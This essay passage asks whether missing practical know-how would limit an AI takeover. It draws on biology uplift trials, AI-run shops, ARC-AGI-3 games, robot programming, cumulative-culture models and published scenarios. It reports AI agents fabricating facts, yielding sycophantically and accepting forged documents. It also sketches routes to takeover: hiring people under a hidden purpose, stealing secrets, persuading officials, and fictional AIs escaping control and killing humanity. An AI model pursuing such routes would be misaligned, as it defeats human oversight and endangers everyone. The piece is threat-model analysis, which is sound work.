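The forecast came from biologists and superforecasters, who expected the models to help far more than they did. The difference in the core tasks was four people against five, which is too small to show whether the models helped or harmed. The models did seem to help people get started and make progress. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the stage, and that group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from somewhat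 less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at the cell culture task without any model. Biologists had expected it to be hard for beginners because it relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Collins's laser builders had needed to meet someone who had done the work, but these beginners had videos, which can show how someone holds a flask without anyone having to describe it. Both groups in the study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

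### Why good answers did not produce finished work

Someone who writes a test question has already done part of the diagnosis by describing what went wrong in the right technical terms and leaving out most of what doesn't matter. A beginner looking at a cloudy flask may not notice the cloudiness or know to mention it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can also recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices cannot. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have shown the model what they had failed to describe.

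The models also made mistakes where the work required exact details. For example, they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling pieces of DNA. In a long project, one such mistake can cancel the benefit of many correct answers. People with models placed their first orders for materials sooner than the other group, but were about equally likely to order the right ones. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

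Part of the problem was how people and models worked together. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices worked only on computers. Those with models beat those with ordinary internet access on seven of eight sets of tasks, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than when novices used them. The laboratory trial may therefore have measured what beginners can get out of a model more than what the model contains.

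Language models can achieve more in the laboratory when skilled people help them. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, to see how GPT-5 would improve a common laboratory method. The model proposed changes, scientists tried them, and the model used their results to propose the next round. Over several rounds, it made the method more efficient and came up with a new mechanism. The scientists could carry out its instructions properly and report what happened. An AI that needed people to do laboratory work would be much better off with scientists like these than with the novices in Hong's trial, though it would first have to get them to cooperate.

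Newer models may also help beginners more. Four new models came out while the trial was running, and METR recommends repeating such trials about every six months. It also wants trials with teams of experts, which would be harder to organise. Anthropic tested biologists with PhDs in 2026, but only on writing plans, which nobody carried out. Those who could use its model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet.

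### What text leaves out

A model that could use everything in its training text would still lack the knowledge missing from that text, much of which concerns particular places. Hugh-Jones asks whether learning to be a town planner in Leeds would prepare an AI to do the same job in Bristol, or whether a trader's skills would carry over between two hedge funds with different approaches. Because people spend years specialising, he expects AI to master fields slowly, one after another, even if it reasons better than any human.

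He may be underestimating how much of this an AI could read once it was inside an organisation. A new employee learns slowly from colleagues and old files, but an AI with access to years of messages and minutes could go through them in a day. It would still miss what people deliberately keep out of messages, such as which manager everyone ignores or who really makes the decisions. Anyone trying to take control of the organisation would need to know these things.

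Secrets are a different kind of gap, because their holders could easily share them in writing but choose not to. Governments do not publish their war plans, and companies guard the details of how they make advanced chips. An AI could narrow down the possibilities from public evidence, but to be sure it would have to steal the information or persuade someone to reveal it.

The novices who learned to culture cells from text and video did so by practising with their own hands. An AI without a body cannot do this, but it may not need to if it can direct people who already have the skill. It could also control robots, though that would also take practice.

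Text also goes out of date. When Cho and colleagues revised their study in October 2026, its main model had learned from text no later than September 2023. Models can now search the internet, so they can find much of what people have published since then. But search cannot find changes that nobody has reported, and an AI that tried to take over would cause such changes itself. A government that discovered the attempt would change its passwords and plans as soon as it could, and would not publish the new ones.

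## AI agents in a shop, in unfamiliar games and with robots

Running a small shop is far easier than a takeover, but it also requires unpublished knowledge, such as which customers are joking and what is in the fridge down the corridor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, have had Claude run shops since early 2025. Researchers have also had models play games without instructions and program a robot. These tasks all require an AI to act and deal with the results, unlike a written test about laboratory work.

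### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a trial of about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers on Slack. It could pay Andon Labs by the hour for physical work, such as restocking. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Claudius kept notes about its balance and other important facts.

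Claudius lost money. It was good at finding products and quickly located two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had asked for. But its customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused to help them make harmful substances, but they talked it into many discounts and got some items for free, including a tungsten cube. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

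In some of its worst decisions, Claudius had been told the local facts it needed but failed to draw the obvious conclusion, which looks like weak reasoning. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out.

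Training better explains the discounts. Developers train models to be helpful, and Anthropic suspects this made Claudius far too willing to agree to requests. One employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It apparently understood the argument, so better reasoning might not have helped. It may also have forgotten its decision, since it could not see its whole history at once.

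Claudius also invented facts. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. At the end of March 2025 it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah, and the next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what set this off. Claudius could ask Andon Labs questions for free, but it had no reason to ask when it had already made up an answer.

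### Checklists, a chief executive and onions

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), the business began to make money and largely stopped having weeks with a loss. Anthropic changed the instructions and tools as well as the models, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better reasoning. Several of the new tools supplied information, letting Claudius always see what it had paid for each item, keep track of customers and orders, and check prices with a web browser.

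One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Prices rose and waiting times got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to an institution's memory, which keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. This is cumulative culture on a small scale. People had seen what went wrong in the first phase and passed on the remedy, because Claudius had not reliably learned it from experience.

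Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, so they had many of the same weaknesses.

Some mistakes involved laws that the agents could easily have looked up on public websites. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead when another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans this kind of contract. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The models had probably come across both laws in training, but they lacked the habit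 of checking whether a law applied.

In another incident, an employee claimed that a whole department had voted to call the new chief executive "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this without evidence and eventually announced that a staff member named Mihir was the actual chief executive. A human newcomer would not have known how the department had voted either, but would probably have asked someone. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training to be helpful, because the models acted like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

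Wall Street Journal reporters, who had no reason to spare Anthropic embarrassment, manipulated its agents even more successfully than its own staff had. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a digest of press reports, they got the agent in their newsroom to give away its entire stock. They also showed the agents an official-looking document in which the board suspended the chief executive's powers, and the agent acting as chief executive accepted it.

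This is only partly reassuring about takeover. An AI trying to take over would not be trying to please people, so it might not give in to requests as Claudius did. But it would still need to recognise forged documents and false claims, and its opponents would try much harder to deceive it than reporters did to get free snacks from Claudius.

### A whole shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop, Andon Market, which opened on 10 April 2026 with a three-year lease and a $100,000 budget. An agent called Luna manages it, and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened. Luna controls the money, orders stock, sets prices, hires staff and draws up their shifts. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna said early on that it could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

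The founders were right. Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* in September 2026 that about $62,000 was left after about four months. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000, while Luna's use of Claude alone had cost about $26,000. The loss on its own proves little, because many new shops lose money at first and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

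Luna's specific mistakes are more informative. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* describes how Luna left the windows empty and ordered too many toilet seat covers. It told staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to phone it about every price, but the staff ignored the instruction and labelled the goods. It also asked $48 for a book whose own label gave the price as $25. Most adults know how shops display and price goods, and much has been written about it, so Luna had very likely learned the facts in training but failed to apply them.

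Other mistakes concerned this particular shop. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked an employee to remove it. A human manager would need the explanation only once. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it had written itself. Luna could acquire local knowledge but had trouble keeping it, and neither case looks mainly like weak reasoning or excessive agreeableness.

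People made up for much of this. Felix Carson, who works in the shop, sometimes ignores Luna's orders to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He called Luna a "decent manager", but also said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Humans also reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

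Luna recruited people easily. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired them, and it later agreed terms with local artists who wanted to sell their work. Agents at Andon Labs' cafés are also good at recruitment. Fortune (2026) reported that one advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. So an AI with money can already get practical knowledge by hiring people, although a company openly paid the wages in these cases. Anyone recruiting for a takeover would have to hide the purpose of the work or find people who supported it.

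### Games without instructions

Running a shop tests so many abilities at once that it is hard to tell which one was lacking when an agent fails. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that mainly test whether a player can learn something new. Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the rules and what counts as winning by trying things.

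The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. A player needs only very basic ideas, such as that objects continue to exist, that they can bounce or fall, and that some pursue goals. No culture has a tradition of playing these games, so they come closer than a shop or a laboratory to measuring reasoning without inherited know-how.

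Ten members of the public tried each game, usually for no more than 20 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it on their first attempt. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each one, though a typical person would probably fail at several.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs. If *a* is the number of actions the model took to finish a level, and *h* is roughly the median for the people who finished it, then

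level score = (h ÷ a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. A level that it doesn't finish scores zero, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one.

To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human. A model that finished every level with that many actions would score 4%. When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, so it must have left most levels unfinished.

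*ARC-AGI-3* also argued, from earlier tests, that AI models' reasoning, unlike that of humans, is tied to their knowledge of a field. If that were generally true, models would reason well only where they already had know-how, so their reasoning could not replace it. Models' scores have since risen greatly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
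| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The two results for Astra come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, built around features from the model's developer, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long conversations. The November scores, from ARC Prize's list, probably come from the second kind of harness, because the list shows the higher of GPT-6's two results.

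Memory made a surprisingly large difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem in July. The Decoder reports that Sol scored so low because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action, and OpenAI claimed that Sol beat Opus 5 when it could keep that reasoning. Some of what looked like weak reasoning was therefore forgetting, as with Luna's staff policy.

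Better memory does not explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI's best score in the standard harness alone rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when Astra kept its reasoning, it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

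Astra devised a compact algebraic shorthand as it played, which it used to record objects, rules and plans. In a separate test, it could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, others to handle fights and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. It was forming a theory of the game and correcting it. Wills needed to do the same with nardoo, but he lacked the strength and time.

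Even these games do not test reasoning without inherited knowledge. Astra's algebra and programming came from human culture, and so did much of what the human players knew. Astra may also have had more relevant practice than they did. The foundation believes that models had been trained on so many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests that the scores became misleading. It made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 quite different from the 25 public ones to prevent this, but outsiders cannot see how many similar games a model was trained on.

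The games are also much more forgiving than most real situations. As ARC Prize says, they have fixed rules and definite goals. The game pauses while the player thinks, each action shows its effect immediately, and the player can restart a failed level. No character lies to the player or changes its plans after learning what the player wants. A perfect score is strong evidence that reasoning and quick experiments can replace know-how in a small, self-contained system. Software is often like this too, but a general or a government is not, and even a shop with mischievous customers is less predictable than these games.

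### A robot dog and a beach ball

Programming a robot involves dealing with real floors and objects, although feedback is still quick. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no robotics expertise to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet. The team with Claude got more done and took about half as long on the four programming tasks that both teams completed. Opus 4.1 could not do the work on its own and got stuck connecting to the robot.

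Ten months later, a newer model managed most of it alone. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same programming tasks three times. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction and approved commands, but gave no other help.

| | Time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team with the internet only, August 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 181 minutes |
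| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, June 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

One team of each kind is too few to measure precisely how much Claude helped people, but the gap between the people and Opus 4.7 is far too large to be luck. The human teams had spent much of their time choosing between ways to connect to the robot's sensors, while Opus 4.7 quickly found the best one. Manuals and programmers' forums contain this kind of know-how, so the model probably benefited from its training data as well as from reasoning. Some of its knowledge was out of date, because it chose an old method for recognising objects, but it still got the robot to detect the ball.

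Opus 4.7 did not get the robot to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it had too little control to bring it back. People who steered the robot by hand could fetch the ball after some practice, because they saw it drift and corrected the next push. The human teams also failed when they had to write a program to fetch the ball, though one of Anthropic's researchers, who knew more about robots, succeeded.

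Missing know-how is therefore a more likely cause than weak reasoning. It is hard to learn from a book how a light ball rolls when a particular robot pushes it, and someone who has programmed robots knows how to make a program respond to small errors. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do the task with more time and better software tools. They also caution that the robot could already walk, so Claude never had to work out how to move its legs. An AI that needed physical work done could use a robot like this for some jobs, but it would still do better to direct a person for delicate ones.

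### Noticing what is missing

A player in ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that finding the missing rules is part of the task. The agents had no such warning about the onion contract, so they needed to suspect that there was something to look up. Burke and Wills had the same difficulty in preparing nardoo.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures something close to this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It looks only at the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know:

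guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions it declined to answer)

In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that leading models guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly. Even a leading model may therefore guess more often than it replies "I don't know". The difference between models probably depends on what developers reward in training, because training does not discourage guessing if wrong answers carry no penalty.

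Guessing could have serious consequences for a long plan. If a plan depended on 20 facts that the AI did not have, and the AI guessed as often as it does in the test, a rate of 59% would leave about 12 false beliefs in the plan that the AI had not flagged as doubtful. At 4% there would be about one, and the AI could ask someone about the other 19 facts or change the plan so that it no longer needed them.

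But the test consists of questions about isolated facts, and an agent at work can often look things up before it answers. Procedures can require this, as when Claudius had to check a delivery date regardless of its confidence. They work best against mistakes that someone has already made, and an AI attempting a takeover would face many situations for which nobody had written a procedure.

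## Many AI copies that share what they learn

Claudius ran its shop better once people had written procedures for it. If AI agents could write down such lessons themselves and share them with one another, they would depend less on know-how people had already worked out. Levy thinks AIs could do this, and might speed it up by testing variants of a practice in simulation. How much they would gain depends on what makes a group's skills grow or decline. The best-known theory about this draws on evidence from Tasmania.

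### How a group can lose its skills

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that Tasmanians had once made some of the missing ones. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 500 years later. Tasmanians probably also lost the skill of making warm clothing.

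Henrich's explanation is that isolation left each person with fewer people to learn from. In his mathematical model, all N learners in a group try to copy its most skilled member. Most of them do worse than that person, and α measures the typical loss. But the results vary, and a few learners do better through luck or experiment. The spread of the results is β. The larger the group, the further its best member is likely to be above the rest, and the next generation copies that member. Average skill therefore changes each generation by

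−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Skill grows only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, this threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. If α is eight times β, it is about 1,674.

| Learners | Change per generation, easier skill (α = 7, β = 1) | Change per generation, harder skill (α = 8, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −2.82 |
| 616 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
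| 800 | +0.26 | −0.74 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | +7.39 | +6.39 |

Tasmania had about 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived. Henrich counts about 800 of them as learners of a typical skill. He excludes children and older people, then half of the remaining adults because men and women had different tasks. In this example, 800 people would slowly improve the easier skill and lose the harder one. That would explain why Tasmanian stone tools got slightly better while other tools disappeared.

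### The dispute over Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt both the model and the historical account. Bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians later made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which took more skill. If a small population loses its hardest techniques first, bone points should have outlasted the canoes.

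Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or only the most common practice, group size made no difference. They add that a group short of gifted people can make up for it by practising more. They also reviewed eight studies that compared population size with other possible causes of complex technology, and only two found that larger populations had more complex tools.

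Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that children first learn from their parents and later copy people who do better. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, this multiplies the whole formula by p, so skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. They also argue that a census is the wrong measure of population, because groups that exchange ideas with their neighbours learn from many more people than their own members.

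The reply answers the objection about parents well. Its point about the census is also reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody knows how many people shared ideas in most past societies. Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper, so their reply does not answer the objection about bone points, and the model remains a doubtful account of what happened in Tasmania. It is still useful for thinking about AI, because it separates three things that AI systems would change: how many learners there are, how much is lost in copying and how much the results vary.

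### Copies that make no mistakes

AI agents can copy a file exactly. If α falls to zero and β stays at 1, skill grows in a group of any size. It grows by 5.18 per round with 100 learners and by 14.39 with a million. Such a population would not lose a technique when its older members died, which is how the Polar Inuit lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks.

But Henrich points out that perfect copying also makes β zero. The whole formula then comes to zero, so the group keeps everything it knows but learns nothing new. Copies of one AI model could come close to this, because they are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes. If β fell to 0.1, a million copies would improve by only 1.44 per round, less than a third as much as 100 learners with a β of 1. It would take about 2 × 10²² copies to match those 100 learners, so in the model, adding copies can't realistically make up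 for a large loss of variety.

Much of the variety in people's techniques comes from copying errors, so people can't easily get variety without also losing knowledge. A thousand AI agents could each change one step of a technique while the original stayed on disk, and all of them could then adopt the best version. A failed experiment would use up time and materials but wouldn't destroy any knowledge. This is an advantage over human groups, provided the agents try different things and can tell which result is best. With a food like cassava, finding out might take years.

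### What Patel and Henrich disagree about

In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Patel asked Henrich whether AIs would be far better than people at social learning. Each new person has to learn everything, but developers can copy an AI together with all it knows. AIs might also exchange information much faster than speech allows, and there could be billions of them. Patel suggested that humans would be like the isolated Tasmanians compared with such a population.

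Henrich agreed that AI has great potential to expand the collective brain, but he worried that such a system would lose some sources of innovation. Many innovations began as copying errors. Chance meetings matter too. Silicon Valley companies, for example, are more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also force people to try new things, and Henrich feared that a very uniform population of AIs would have too few such shocks.

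Patel replied that AIs could in effect meet everybody at once. That may be less useful than it sounds. If everyone hears about the first good idea immediately, they may all stop looking for a better one. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of AI agents, cites earlier research in which groups of language models innovated most when only some of their members were in contact. Human history may have worked similarly. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that hunter-gatherers made complex tools by combining inventions from groups that lived apart but stayed in touch.

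Patel also imagined copying an entire company. Nobody knows exactly why SpaceX works so well, and successful companies tend to decline as people leave. If all of SpaceX's employees were AIs, someone could make a thousand copies of the company and set each to work on a different hardware problem. Henrich answered that a perfect copy might stop working within a decade because the world had changed. He then suggested keeping many different versions as a remedy.

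Most of Henrich's worries therefore concern how people set up a population of AIs, and designers could address them by adding random variation, limiting contact between the AIs or giving them different work. His doubts about invention are harder to address. He argues that the medieval Church transformed European society by breaking up large kin groups, and he is not sure an AI would have thought of that. But on his account, no person planned that outcome either. It emerged over centuries, and a population of AIs might also need a long time to learn which institutions worked.

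Patel and Henrich agreed that Henrich's research makes it less likely that a single superintelligence would be extremely powerful. Patel still thought individual intelligence limits what a group can learn, since no amount of collective learning would get ants to the moon. Henrich replied that most human societies never reached the moon either, and that science had to evolve culturally, but he accepted that chimpanzees could not develop science without genetic change. A simulation in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) supports the view that individual ability and culture strengthen each other. Populations that had both social learning and general knowledge to guide their inventions found about twice as many items as those with social learning alone. Language models have extensive general knowledge, so their experiments should be much better than random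 changes.

### Would AIs keep people for their variety?

Levy's main reason for optimism is that if AIs need variety, they might get it from humans. He values the way rivals test each other's theories, and warns that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. He concludes that AIs would want people to live well enough to keep investigating questions that interest the AIs. He concedes that AIs might simulate human variety instead, but suspects that using real people would be more efficient.

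Dong and Yakura (2026) tested something close to this in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors, then asked three language models to write as each participant, given details such as the person's age, sex, education and first language. Every simulated set of metaphors was less varied than every human set, and the most varied simulated set reached 75.3% of the variety of people working without AI. Having the models write in the participants' native languages increased the variety, but not enough to match the human sets. Making the models' word choice more random also helped, until about one in seven of one model's words was gibberish.

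This supports Levy's guess, at least for these models and this task. But variety is useful to an AI only if it leads to better answers, and the experiment does not show that people's extra variety would help with engineering or strategy. Giving an AI a few lines about someone's background is also a crude way to have it imitate them, and an AI with years of their letters might imitate them better.

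However, when people received ideas from a model, their metaphors became more alike, although independent judges rated the individual metaphors higher. Each writer therefore has a reason to use the model even though the group loses variety. If people come to rely on AI for ideas, they may lose the variety that Levy thinks would protect them.

AI agents seem to have trouble producing variety by themselves. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how many clearly different ideas groups of agents produced. When the groups grew from three agents to seven, the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that larger groups of AI agents do better, but with clearly diminishing returns. It also warns that more variety is not always better, because groups with extreme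 differences in values become unstable.

Even if human variety were very valuable, it would give AIs little reason to leave humans in control. An AI that wanted original ideas could keep people comfortable and curious while making all the important decisions itself. Levy also says people would be more useful if they did not fall too far behind, so his argument offers the least protection when AIs are furthest ahead. He hopes people would keep up by adopting the AIs' inventions, but the AIs might not share them.

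### Manuals that agents write for themselves

Developers usually stop adjusting a model's parameters when training ends, so what an agent learns at work has to be saved in notes or used to train a later model. A common kind of note is a "skill", a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with small programs. Copies can easily share know-how this way, because any agent that can open the folder can use it.

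*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested such folders on 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science. Skills that people had selected raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of models and software. On three of the combinations, it also had agents write their own skills before starting work.

| Model | Success without skills | Change with skills selected by people | Change with skills the agent wrote |
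|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The agents did worse with their own instructions than with none. Sometimes they never found the instructions during the task, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the instructions were confidently wrong. But the agents wrote the instructions before trying the task, so they could not include anything learned from experience. The result shows that an agent cannot make up for missing know-how by writing itself a manual, but leaves open whether agents can learn from their work. *SkillJuror* (2026) mentions a newer system, SkillGen, that writes skills after analysing successful and failed attempts. The models in the table are also older than the ones that mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games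 in November, and those newer models might write better instructions.

The study also found that good instructions more than made up for one model's lower ability. In the same software, GLM 5.1 succeeded on 32.7% of tasks without skills and 58.4% with them, while the stronger GPT-5.5 succeeded on 51.5% without them. The instructions helped most in natural science and least in mathematics, probably because the models had already learned more of what they needed for mathematics in training.

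Agents also have trouble finding useful advice in a large library. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 of these tasks with a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to open, and again when irrelevant skills were mixed in with the useful ones. If a million agents each added a page a day, the library would soon hold far more advice than any of them could sort through.

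### Experiments with generations of agents

*Language and Experience* (2025) examined whether knowledge builds up when agents pass it on repeatedly. Simulated players of ten video games each left a message for the next player. Over ten generations, performance improved in every game that the players had not mastered at the start. But messages could also mislead. In one case, two strategies were possible, and performance sometimes fell because a message describing only one discouraged later players from trying the other.

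Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had groups of small language models solve mathematics problems and check one another's answers. The answers that passed went into a shared memory, and the models trained on them. Their scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points on average. Checking was the most important step, which fits the failure of the unchecked manuals in *SkillsBench*. The models also had to train on the results to keep improving from round to round.

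Mathematics is a favourable case because other models can often spot a wrong answer. *TerraLingua* put agents in a harsher world, where they had to find food on a grid and lived for at most 100 time steps. They could leave written notes that remained after they died. In one run, reports of first meetings led to proposals for working together, then to rules for sharing food, and then to a detailed plan that drew on other agents' food maps. This looks like cumulative culture, although another language model judged which notes had built on which.

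The notes did not clearly help the agents survive. Populations that could read them lasted 1,671 steps on average, compared with 2,251 for populations that could write notes but not read them. Giving agents a longer memory cut survival to 755 steps. The researchers suspect that the extra text overloaded the agents, which ran on a fairly small model. A stronger model might cope better, but agents can accumulate documents without accumulating know-how. Inuit technology went through a harder test than these notes did, because people froze to death if they got it wrong.

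### Where a thousand copies help

These experiments weaken premise 4, the claim that an AI could not acquire missing know-how in time. Agents can already improve by sharing results that they can reliably check. A thousand agents, each running a shop, could each try a different discount policy and compare profits after a month. Agents that talk to millions of people during ordinary work could likewise learn a lot about how to persuade them.

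Having many copies helps much less when their attempts affect one another. If one agent tries to bribe an official and the official reports it, the other 999 face people who are on their guard. There are also only a few governments and armies to practise on. The agents would not learn from simulations how a particular general would respond to something new.

Sharing also spreads mistakes, and copies have the same weaknesses, as Claudius and its AI boss did. A forged document that deceives one copy may deceive them all, and a false entry in a shared memory could reach every agent that trusts it. People who discovered a takeover attempt could plant such entries. To guard against this, the group would need members that differ enough to catch one another's errors, but those members might also disagree about whether to take over.

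## Published takeover scenarios and the knowledge they require

Even a large population of AI copies would have to turn what it learned into control over people, factories and armies. Two detailed public scenarios describe how that might happen, and readers can consider what the AI would need to know at each stage.

### Sable and Agent-5

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a fictional AI called Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) outlines the plot. At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when the book came out in 2025. Sable escapes the control of the company that trained it, gains access to biological laboratories, and causes a pandemic that lasts for years. It then improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic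 factories that can copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong. They sketch other ways the scenario could begin, including one without any breakthrough, in which AI spreads gradually through the economy until coordinated AIs could exclude humanity if they tried. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they deliberately made Sable's rise slow because a faster one would have seemed less plausible to readers.

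In 2025 Kokotajlo, who had earlier written about the conquistadors, published a longer story, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland and other colleagues. By September 2027 a fictional company is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI researcher that thinks about fifty times as fast as a human. Agent-4 wants knowledge and influence and hardly cares about people. An oversight committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the US government and takes charge of new industrial zones, while a Chinese AI does much the same in China. The two AIs reach an agreement, robots make human workers unnecessary, and in 2030 the AIs' joint successor kills almost everyone. In an alternative ending, people slow the project down and stay in control.

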